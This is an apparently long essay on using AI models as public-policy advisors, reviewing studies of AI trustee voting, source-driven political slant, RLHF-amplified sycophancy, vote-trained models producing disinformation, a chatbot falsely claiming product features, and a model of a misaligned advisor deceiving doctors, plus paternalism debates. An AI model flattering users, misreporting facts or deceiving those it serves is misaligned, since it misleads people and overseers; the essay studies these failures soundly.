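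| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% | 80% | 73% |

Most of the change came from Republicans and from voters with incomes under $50,000. Republicans' votes moved towards both the experts and the models' defaults, and their agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. Among voters with incomes under $50,000, agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 54% to 76%, and agreement with experts on the other policies rose from 79% to 88%. Among those with incomes above $100,000, agreement with the default rose only from 73% to 78%.

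The wellbeing scores may not show that the trustee corrected these voters' mistakes about their interests, though a supporter of the outcome objective might say it did. Maria's objection to universal healthcare could be one of principle, and her wellbeing score gives that little weight. The scores also depend on the model's own predictions of each policy's effects, which no one checked against results.

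All four models opposed raising tariffs by default, as most economists do. The figures here measure agreement with that default, so a higher figure means more opposition to raising tariffs. When the Claude models acted as trustees, agreement rose from 63% to 99% for Sonnet and from 57% to 91% for Haiku, so their votes moved towards the experts' view. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 60% to 56%.

For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 64% to 3%. This drop is weak evidence of protectionism, because the appendix by Fulay and colleagues shows that the same trustee also voted to keep tariffs low for all 100 people. It approved nearly every tariff proposal, and it did the same with proposals to allow and to ban genetically modified food. Claude Haiku had a similar problem with the food question. Averaging over both wordings removes much of this tendency from the overall results, but officials who asked such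 a model about one proposal in one wording could get a "yes" that reflected only its tendency to agree.

The appendix also contains an exception to the finding that the models' defaults matched the experts. Claude Sonnet's default answer was no both to banning genetically modified food and to allowing it.

Current models could be less inclined to say yes than older ones, and better at estimating a policy's effects. But better estimates wouldn't stop a model from leaning towards its default position on abortion or immigration, where people disagree largely about values.

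### Political slant in voting advice

A more recent experiment suggests that slant can also come from what a model reads. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, researchers created 36,300 fictional Japanese voters during the country's 2026 snap election and asked several models which party each should vote for. The voters' policy views mattered most, as they should. Changing a voter's position on one issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing their gender or region moved them by at most 7.

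But for left-leaning voters, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which held about 0.9% of lower house seats. Several other parties had similar positions on the issues in the test, so matching views to parties neutrally would have spread the recommendations more widely. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the basic experiment with newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

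The likely reason is that the Communist Party publishes a free daily newspaper online, while Japan's main newspapers increasingly block AI companies from reading their sites. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked the models to sort websites into news and public relations, the models often classified the party's site as independent news. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the researchers didn't test what the models would recommend without the party's site.

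A policy advisor could go wrong in the same way without having any political opinion. If landlords' associations publish their studies for free and academic journals charge for theirs, an advisor that searches the web may rely too much on the landlords' studies. Tenants' groups could also publish free studies, and both groups have more reason to do so as more officials use AI. Free Systems recommends that an advisor accept people's stated values but check politicians' claims against independent evidence. For a policy advisor, that means showing officials which sources a forecast depends on and whether the forecast changes without them.

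### How far to rely on an advisor that might be misaligned

Worse, the advisor may be misaligned, pursuing aims that conflict with those of the people it serves. Checking its claims against known facts may not reveal this. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) give the example of a risky medical treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. Doctors gain 1 point for each patient they help and lose 1 for each they harm. They know the 40% figure but not who will benefit. The AI has an extra piece of information about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%.

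Suppose the treatment would benefit everyone in the smaller group and no one in the larger group. If an honest AI reports this, the doctors treat the smaller group and gain 40 points per 100 patients. A misaligned AI can report that the treatment helps two-thirds of the larger group and no one in the smaller one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the same share of all patients who actually benefit, so the report fits everything the doctors know. They treat the larger group, harm everyone in it and lose 60 points, whereas they would have lost none by ignoring the AI and treating no one.

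In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) give the people in charge two ways to limit the damage. They can fix what share of each group receives the treatment, so that the AI chooses only who gets it, and they can restrict the information the AI uses. Fudenberg and Liang then weigh the best case, in which the AI helps the people in charge, against the worst case, in which it works against them.

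The same reasoning applies to a job-training course that helps 45% of young applicants and wastes the others' time. Suppose each person helped counts as one point gained, and each person whose time is wasted counts as one point lost. With full information and 45 places per 100 applicants, a helpful AI gains 45 points and a hostile one loses 45. Now suppose officials give the AI only information that can identify sure successes but can never put anyone's chance of benefiting below 40%. The AI can then identify at most about 8 sure successes per 100 applicants, so officials offer 8 places. A helpful AI gains about 8 points. A hostile one, at worst, gives the places to people with a 40% chance and loses less than 2 points. The restriction gives up most of the possible gain but improves the ratio of gain to loss from 1:1 to 5:1.

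This works best in groups where the outcome is most uncertain. If the course helps only 10% of a group, no restriction of this kind can raise the ratio above 1.25 to 1. The model's main result is that cautious officials should rely on the AI first in groups with a success rate near 50%, then extend its use to more predictable groups as the officials become more willing to accept risk. For example, officials who give the worst case three times as much weight as the best case would use the AI only where between a third and two-thirds of people benefit, and would follow the existing evidence elsewhere.

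An advisor to a city could have a similarly limited role. Officials might give its forecast considerable weight on mild rent caps, where the evidence is mixed, but ask for much more proof before letting it change their minds about a permanent 3% cap that covers new buildings, where the evidence is stronger. This would also make it harder for a slanted or hostile advisor to do damage, since it would have the most influence where officials had the least reason to expect either answer.

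The model describes two extremes, but a real advisor may be helpful on most questions and slanted on a few. The model also fits laws less well than programmes that handle many separate cases. Officials can give an AI control over 8 training places in every 100, but a town can't cap rents in 8% of its housing market and learn how a cap would affect the whole market. For such a decision, officials still need to know how often the advisor has been right about similar laws, and research so far has tested AI's accuracy mostly on experiments.

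## What training on approval or on outcomes does to an advisor

An advisor's reliability also depends on what its developers reward in training. They can't reward approval or good outcomes directly, only a measure of them, such as raters' choices or rents a year later. The harder they train a model to score well on the measure, the more it exploits any gap between the measure and what they wanted. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

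### From ratings to sycophancy

Training on approval tends to produce sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for training on ratings.

Suppose a user writes that a rent cap will make flats easier to find and asks for advice. One answer agrees and another corrects the mistake. A rater may prefer the answer that agrees because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. If 60% of raters prefer it, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 points higher, which is ln(0.6/0.4).

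The developer then trains the model to give high-scoring answers. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the chance of an answer y after training is proportional to

(chance of y before training) × e^(β × r(y))

where r(y) is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer optimises. If all agreeing answers lead all correcting ones by 0.41 points, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for every unit of β:

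| Chance of agreeing before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 5 | After training, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

With enough optimisation, a model that agreed with the user in three answers out of ten comes to agree almost every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction. A model that almost always corrected the user changes much less, at least under moderate optimisation.

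The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons, but 95% reject it in a tenth, the average score still favours correction. A few errors that almost everyone recognises can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Mistakes about rent control are unlikely to have this effect, because so many people share them.

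Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual quiz questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

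They also drew several answers from a model and kept whichever scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more accurate on the rest. Training on ratings therefore improves accuracy in many cases but does harm where raters reward mistakes. Such cases may be more common in policy advice than in quiz questions, which have undisputed answers.

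One possible remedy is to have different people write the questions and rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, because raters would be less likely to share the user's mistake. It would help less with folk economics, since a rater picked from the public may well hold the same belief about rents as the user.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 points would keep the model's rate of agreement at 30%. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false. For a rent cap, this requires a forecast of its effects, so an advisor corrected this way would depend on the same forecast as one trained on outcomes.

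Developers have known about the problem for years. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), earlier research by Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI traced part of the problem to training on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

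Newer models haven't removed the wider concern. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often AI undermines people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing, although that may be partly because people are asking different questions.

### Training a model to win votes

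Votes measure public approval more directly than ratings do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write campaign statements that would win votes. They used the biographies of 1,024 political candidates for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each candidate, the model wrote competing statements. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated voters with different personalities, who commented on the statements and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o checked the statements for disinformation and for populist rhetoric that sets "the people" against an enemy.

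| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Statements with populist rhetoric, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

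All four trained versions won more votes and produced more disinformation, even though they were instructed to be truthful. One Llama version gained 4.9 points in vote share, with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The paper's summary pairs that vote gain with figures from Qwen, which produced 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. These percentages are relative increases. Training added about 13 to 15 statements with disinformation per 1,000.

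El and Zou found similar side effects when they trained models to sell products and attract attention on social media. The one clear exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, while in Qwen's it rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. So competition for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The simulated voters are the experiment's main weakness. There were only 20, and GPT-4o-mini played them all. It also played a second audience, based on demographic profiles instead of biographies, which gave broadly similar results. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a candidate who makes things up. The automatic checks for disinformation and populism were reasonably good, and each matched a human's judgment on 18 of 20 statements.

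Real voters may be little better at catching false claims about a policy's effects, because they can't look up what a rent cap will do to their town in ten years. Training an advisor to win their support would then reward it for exaggerating the benefits. Some developers restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job.

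### Why outcomes are hard to reward

Training on outcomes would avoid these problems if developers could measure outcomes quickly and completely, but with public policy they rarely can. Results arrive late and have causes other than the policy, and the available measures cover only part of what matters. The British government faced all three difficulties when it paid companies to reduce reoffending.

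The Ministry of Justice's probation contracts, which Gilbert uses as an example of a bad forecast, were part of a programme called Transforming Rehabilitation. In February 2015 eight mainly private suppliers took over the programme's 21 Community Rehabilitation Companies in England and Wales. The contracts were worth up to £3.7 billion, according to *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. That included about £259 million in payment by results, which the companies could expect if they cut the reoffending rate by 3.7 percentage points.

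The results took two years to arrive. The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) reviewed the programme again when the companies had been at work for four years, but its reoffending figures ended in March 2017. The delay continued to the end, when *Final proven reoffending statistics for Community Rehabilitation Companies* (2021), published in October, gave results for offenders from the last three months of 2019. Gilbert sees this as the deeper failure, because there was no early signal that anyone should intervene. An AI developer who waited two years to learn whether a recommendation had worked would probably have replaced the model by then.

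The ministry also could not tell what had caused the results. Reoffending depends partly on housing, work and addiction treatment, which other services provide. The share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2011 and March 2017, but the companies took over only in 2015, and the figure includes people the probation service never supervised. Only six of the 21 companies achieved statistically significant reductions across all their groups of offenders.

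An AI trained on raw results could likewise credit a housing policy with the success of the prosperous cities that happen to adopt it.

The ministry also had to choose whether to measure how many people reoffend at all (a yes-or-no rate) or how often they reoffend (a frequency measure). The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22% over the same period. Suppose that 30 of every 100 offenders had reoffended three times each, for a total of 90 offences. If the share falls to 27.5% and each reoffender commits 22% more offences, the total rises to about 101, even though the yes-or-no rate has improved.

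A company paid only on the yes-or-no rate has no financial reason to keep helping someone who has already reoffended once. The contracts reduced this problem by including a payment for lower frequency, but companies could earn it only if they had also improved the yes-or-no rate. The audit doesn't show that companies deliberately neglected frequent offenders. Both the 22% increase and the fall in the overall rate cover people the companies never supervised.

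Having several measures also lets people choose the one that suits them. Three days after the audit appeared, a speaker in the House of Commons said that the new model had "delivered in some ways" (Parallel Parliament, *Privatised Probation System*, 2019). The speaker cited the lower yes-or-no rate but admitted that the frequency measure had risen. By the end of 2019, the ministry had adjusted the yes-or-no measure and 18 companies were achieving significant reductions on it, but the ministry had already decided to end the contracts.

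Some effects fell outside both measures. The programme extended supervision to people serving sentences of less than a year, who could then be sent back to prison for breaking its conditions. Their share of all recalls to prison rose from 3% in January 2015 to 36% in September 2018.

Payment by results was only one reason for the programme's failure. If the companies had met the target, these payments would have made up about 7% of the contracts' value. Two years into the contracts, the companies were also receiving between 16% and 48% less work than the ministry had planned for, and it had tested the effect of only a 2% fall. They had expected a combined profit of £269 million when they bid, but by March 2018 they faced a loss of £294 million. They cut back on investment and new ideas, which the payments were supposed to encourage.

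According to Clinks (2019), a charity for voluntary organisations in criminal justice, a parliamentary committee found that the ministry failed to run adequate pilots of its model, rushed to sign the contracts before the 2015 election, and didn't see that payment by results was unsuitable for probation.

Gilbert's figure of £467 million for ending the contracts early also needs correcting. The National Audit Office attributes £171 million of it to ending the contracts and £296 million to earlier changes meant to keep the companies stable. The total cost of up to £2.3 billion was still lower than the ministry first expected.

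A developer could avoid a long wait by rewarding an advisor for early results, but this can lead the advisor to repeat the public's mistake. The early results of rent control are mostly savings for tenants, so an advisor trained on them would learn to recommend strict caps, as would one trained on approval.

### Learning in a small economy

Two systems from 2022 avoided the delay by using an economy small enough to run many times. One learned to win votes and the other to maximise a measure of welfare.

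In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI on approval. In their game, four players received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among the players. The researchers recorded people playing and voting on different rules, trained simulated players to imitate them, and then trained the AI to design a rule that would win the simulated players' votes.

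New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for one. The AI's rule won a majority against alternatives that included equal shares. It partly offset the players' unequal starting positions by rewarding people for how much they gave relative to what they had, and it returned little to those who contributed little.

These votes were better informed than an opinion poll on a rent cap, because the players had played under both rules and seen how others responded. But the game lasted only minutes and had no outsiders, such as future residents, who might suffer from the rule. A rule can also win a majority by treating a minority badly, and the training had no separate safeguard against this.

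In *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues trained an AI planner on outcomes instead. Simulated workers with different skills gathered materials, traded them and built houses for money. The planner set income tax rates and shared the revenue equally among the workers. It learned to maximise equality multiplied by total income, while the workers learned to do as well as they could under each tax system. If total income is 100 and equality is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 60. A tax that lowers income to 90 but raises equality to 0.7 scores 63, so training favours that tax.

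An early version of the work reported that the planner scored 16% higher than a leading formula from tax theory. The planner achieved its results even though some workers learned to game the tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The simulation therefore included an equilibrium effect that voters often overlook. But it left out any form of consent, since the researchers chose the measure of welfare and the workers couldn't vote or object that a tax was unfair.

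Later work has brought the two approaches closer together. In 2025 Koster and colleagues published an experiment in which an AI learned to allocate a shared resource so as to maximise players' total return. They then studied what it did and designed a similar rule that was easier to explain, and players liked it better. Karten and colleagues' *LLM Economist* (2025) replaced the simple workers with language models playing people drawn from American census statistics, and let them vote on who should set taxes. These economies are still simulations or games, so success in them doesn't show that an advisor could predict what landlords in a real town would do.

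### Approval after seeing the consequences

Developers can also keep approval as the reward but ask for it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, using reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A chatbot advises a customer, the customer makes a choice, and a separate model simulates what happens next. An evaluator rates the advice only after this simulation.

In ordinary training on ratings, the evaluator predicts how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction with false promises. Under the new method, the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the simulation more optimistic.

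Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with a language model playing the customers and evaluators. As they trained one chatbot on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but the true value of their choices fell. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that a television had the 8K resolution a customer needed when it didn't. The version trained with hindsight said none of the televisions had it.

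The researchers then tested both kinds of training on 200 people. Each participant had a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
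| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

A true value of −1 means the product didn't meet the requirement, 0 means the person bought nothing, and 1 means they bought the cheapest suitable product. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the result, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have missed the difference.

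The benefit extended a little beyond shopping. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and training with hindsight lowered it to 0.667.

To train an advisor on rent caps, the simulation could show a home-seeker the longer search and the $2,000 yearly loss before asking what they thought of the recommendation. This would reward something close to informed endorsement, though it wouldn't settle conflicts of interest.

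The method also depends heavily on the simulation. It's easy to simulate whether a television has the right resolution, but a simulated town that left out landlords' decisions would show home-seekers better outcomes than they were likely to get. Their hindsight ratings would then reward the same mistake as before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages and long delays will need more elaborate simulations.

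### What developers and governments now require

OpenAI also publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version, which is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

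OpenAI's Model Spec rejects a simple version of either objective. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because it will fail in cases people haven't thought through, and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Under the Spec, the model should consider how a person might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and mention these where appropriate. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

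This is close to informed endorsement, and it rules out simulating informed citizens and acting on their imagined consent. An official who asks for help with a rent cap should hear how landlords may respond and then decide. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and relies more on judgement than on rules. The January 2026 version asks Claude to avoid sycophancy, to give balanced information on political questions, and by default not to volunteer opinions on contested ones. It also asks Claude to avoid false balance by generally speaking plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like the answer.

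Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. That label is politically disputed, so a later administration could apply the same principle very differently.

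Under all three documents, an advisor should be accurate about facts and restrained on contested values. This is fairly easy when it explains a policy. It can forecast that a cap will reduce the number of flats to let, say how sure it is, and leave the town to decide whether tenants' security is worth the loss. Ranking policies is harder, because the advisor has to weigh the interests of tenants, home-seekers and owners against each other.

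Published rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* tested 16 models against their developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average score, 84%. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including one against political manipulation. Both models are now old. An agency choosing a current one could run a simple test by asking for the effects of a rent cap twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. The tone might reasonably differ, but the forecast should be the same.

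## Whether advising against the majority's beliefs is paternalistic

An advisor that reports its forecast honestly will sometimes have to tell most of a town's residents that they are mistaken, and some residents will call this paternalistic. Whether it is depends on what paternalism is and on how the advisor and the officials who use it handle the disagreement.

### Two accounts of paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that one person acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

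- The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person hasn't consented.
- The first person acts only because they believe it will make the other better off, or promote the other's interests or values.

Interference includes using force, lying to people, and withholding information they have a right to. A doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis to spare a patient distress can therefore be paternalistic without stopping the patient from doing anything.

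The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that the core of paternalism is a negative judgement about someone's ability to look after their own interests, and that acting on this judgement fails to treat them as a free and equal citizen. On this account, even a policy that gives people more options can be paternalistic. For example, a council that gives poor tenants food vouchers because it expects them to waste cash takes nothing from them, but it still treats them as unable to manage money.

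One difficulty for Quong is that such a judgement may be true and well supported. People differ in how well they make decisions, and no one thinks their equal moral status depends on being equally good at it. But negative judgements can still lower people's standing among their neighbours. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the votes that AI trustees cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes changed most. A real advisor that visibly corrected those groups more than others could stigmatise them, even if each correction was sound.

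### Contradicting people openly

Open advice doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition for paternalism, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. If an advisor publishes a forecast against a rent cap, along with its reasons, residents can still campaign and vote for the cap, and they now know more about it.

The advice is harder to defend on Quong's account, because the advisor judges that the residents are wrong about how landlords will respond. But that mistake doesn't imply that they can't run their own lives. About half of the Berkeley and Brown students in the tax experiment made a similar one. Giving residents reasons also assumes that they can weigh those reasons. An advisor that told them only that experts know better would come closer to what Quong objects to.

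### Choosing facts to steer people

The charge of paternalism is much stronger when an advisor selects facts to get people to vote a particular way. Dworkin points out that a speaker can deceive people with true statements. Even the wording of a single fact can steer them. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% survive it than if told that 10% die.

Whether an omission is paternalistic depends on the reason for it, since every briefing leaves something out. An advisor that leaves out a sitting tenant's $700 saving from the rent cap because it thinks the amount is trivial is making an editorial judgement, perhaps a bad one. It is steering tenants if it leaves the figure out because knowing it might lead them to vote the wrong way. Officials can check for this by asking whether the advisor would have mentioned a $700 saving that supported its own recommendation.

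Epistemic paternalism usually means interfering with people's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good (roughly, so that they believe more truths and fewer falsehoods). Some philosophers defend a limited form of it. According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Alvin Goldman coined the term for cases in which whoever controls a communication replaces the audience's judgement with their own to improve what the audience believes. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposed modelled democracy, developed the idea further.

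Goldman's main example is a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. This seems reasonable, but a court has safeguards that an AI advisor may lack. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can argue over what to exclude, and a higher court can review the judge's decision. If an AI advisor quietly leaves information out of a town's briefings, the town may not know there is anything to dispute.

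Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that withholding a fact to correct one belief can distort others, because people use the same evidence to answer many questions. If an advisor hides the $700 saving to help residents see the harm to home-seekers, residents may wrongly conclude that tenants who support the cap are foolish or dishonest. They may also distrust the whole forecast when they notice their neighbours saving money. Joshi argues that a paternalist would need an exceptionally strong epistemic position to justify interfering, and that people rarely have one.

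### Paternalistic AI for consumers and for voters

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic about AI that guides people's choices. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines" that help consumers who lack information or make predictable mistakes. They are meant to reduce "internalities", the costs people impose on their future selves, for example by buying a cheap fridge that uses a lot of electricity. Because consumers care about different things, Sunstein wants the advice to be personal and people to remain largely free to ignore it. Sunstein also accepts that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people's mistakes.

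In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein says choice engines might also take account of harm to others, and might nudge or even require consumers to do the same. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that such systems can improve welfare while respecting people's autonomy and dignity. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the choice engine's greatest danger is "that it works". Liberals such as John Stuart Mill defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that people know best what suits them. If AI becomes better than people at identifying what suits them, that defence weakens, even if people formally keep the right to choose.

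The right to ignore advice also protects voters less than it protects consumers. Someone who dislikes a recommended fridge can buy another, but a resident who dislikes a recommended rent law can't opt out of it once the town adopts it.

Tailoring political advice to each person raises another difficulty. An advisor could tell sitting tenants about neglected repairs, home-seekers about longer searches and owners about falling property values. Each message might be true and relevant to its recipient, but the town would have no common account of the rent cap to argue about, and residents could find out what the advisor had left out only by comparing their messages.

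### Advising officials in private

Governments often receive advice in confidence, and an official who asks for a forecast has consented to hear it. Whether keeping the forecast confidential is paternalistic towards residents depends on why officials do it. If they hide it because they think it would upset or confuse the public, they may be withholding information that residents have a right to, for the residents' supposed good. Hiding it to avoid embarrassment may be worse, but it isn't paternalistic, because it isn't meant to benefit residents.

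An advisor with the outcome objective may have its own reason to prefer secrecy. If residents would reject a beneficial policy once they understood the case for it, keeping them ignorant would lead to better results. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged acts by how much happiness they produce, accepted a general form of this conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*. He held that it can sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. He saw that this doctrine would itself do harm if it were widely known, so he concluded that it too should stay largely secret.

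Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, described an outlook that divides society into an elite who understand the real reasons for policy and a population that the elite manages. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. An AI advisor that shares its reasoning only with ministers could create the same division.

A defender of the outcome objective can answer that secrecy usually backfires. Suppose hiding the reasons for a policy gains a town $10,000, but exposure would cost it $500,000 in lost trust. Secrecy does more harm than good on average if the chance of exposure is above 2%. This is a good practical argument, but it makes honesty depend on the risk of being caught. Williams's complaint about the relationship between rulers and ruled would still apply if that risk were zero.

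### The publicity test

Under a stricter rule, an advisor's method fails if most of the people the advisor serves would reject it once it was explained to them, or if it works only while they don't know about it. The explanation would have to cover what the advisor aims for, how it chooses which facts to mention, and how it weighs one group's gains against another's.

Sunstein proposes a related condition for nudges, which influence people by changing how options are presented without removing any. Officials should disclose them, for example by saying that they changed a default to encourage clean energy. But disclosure alone is too weak a test. Dworkin points out that a government could announce that it will broadcast subliminal health messages, and people could still object that it was manipulating them.

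Influence can work even when people know about it. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well after patients learned that it had been chosen because defaults usually affect people's choices. Openness should be even less of a problem for an advisor that gives good reasons, since those reasons don't have to go unnoticed to work.

The test also allows some secrecy. If news of a coming rent cap would make owners sell early, residents might accept a public rule that such forecasts stay confidential until the council votes and are published afterwards. A rule that let officials hide any forecast the public might dislike would be much harder to defend to residents.

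People may judge a method by whether they like its results. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, which Dworkin also describes, people on the left supported nudges when they were illustrated with liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when they were illustrated with conservative ones. People on the right did the reverse. People should therefore be asked whether they accept an advisor's method before anyone knows what it will recommend, and be shown examples in which it favours different sides. Their acceptance isn't enough to make the method fair, because a majority might accept one that ignores a minority's losses.

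### Telling people only what they already believe

The charge of disrespect can also apply to an advisor that never contradicts anyone. Suppose an advisor forecasts that the rent cap will cost each home-seeker $2,000 a year, but recommends the cap because 80% of the town favours it and doesn't mention the forecast. If it stays silent because it assumes residents couldn't understand or cope with the forecast, it makes the negative judgement that Quong describes and resembles the doctor who hides a diagnosis.

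An advisor that stays silent to win approval isn't motivated by the residents' good, so Dworkin would not call its silence paternalistic. The silence is closer to flattery, but it harms people looking for homes just as much as paternalistic silence would.

This doesn't refute the endorsement objective. An advisor can say that most residents want the cap, recommend it for that reason, and add that it expects the cap to reduce the number of flats available to rent. Residents who still support the cap then do so knowing the forecast. The advisor would fail the publicity test only if it relied on residents not knowing what it had left out.

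### Overriding the majority

Suppose the council accepts the advisor's forecast and rejects the cap, although 800 of the town's 1,000 households want it. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, argues that a single act can be paternalistic towards some people and not others, depending on whom it interferes with, who benefits and who objects. For example, a product safety law is paternalistic towards libertarians who want to buy a dangerous chainsaw, but not towards customers who welcome the protection.

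In the invented town, the 200 owners welcome the council's decision to reject the cap. The 550 sitting tenants object, but the cap would have saved them $700 a year, so the council has put other people's interests ahead of theirs rather than acting for their good. Only the 250 home-seekers both want the cap and stand to lose from it, so the charge of paternalism applies to at most a quarter of the households.

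The charge of paternalism is doubtful even in the case of the home-seekers. Rejecting the cap leaves them free to live as they did before and denies them only a law that would restrict owners. Bryan Caplan similarly argues in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mainly prevents the majority from bossing consumers around. A seat-belt law is more clearly paternalistic, because it restricts drivers largely for their own safety.

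Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much is acceptable. A "weak" paternalist would correct people's mistakes about facts but not about values. In Dworkin's example, we may restrain someone who jumps from a window because they think they will float, but not someone who jumps because they value spontaneity. A weak paternalist would let a council overrule the home-seekers, whose mistake about landlords is factual, but not people who oppose a policy on principle.

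"Soft" paternalism permits less interference. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and no one can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would stop him, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. A council can warn its residents, so the nearest equivalent is to postpone a vote until they have heard the forecast. The council would then have to respect the result.

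The 800 households can also object that the council had no right to overrule them, whatever its motive. This objection is about authority, and it would apply even if the council did nothing paternalistic.

### Whether knowledge gives a right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the law should be, but in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he denies that this entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics' right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true, and if they were powerful enough they could decide that for themselves. The same objection applies to rule by economists.

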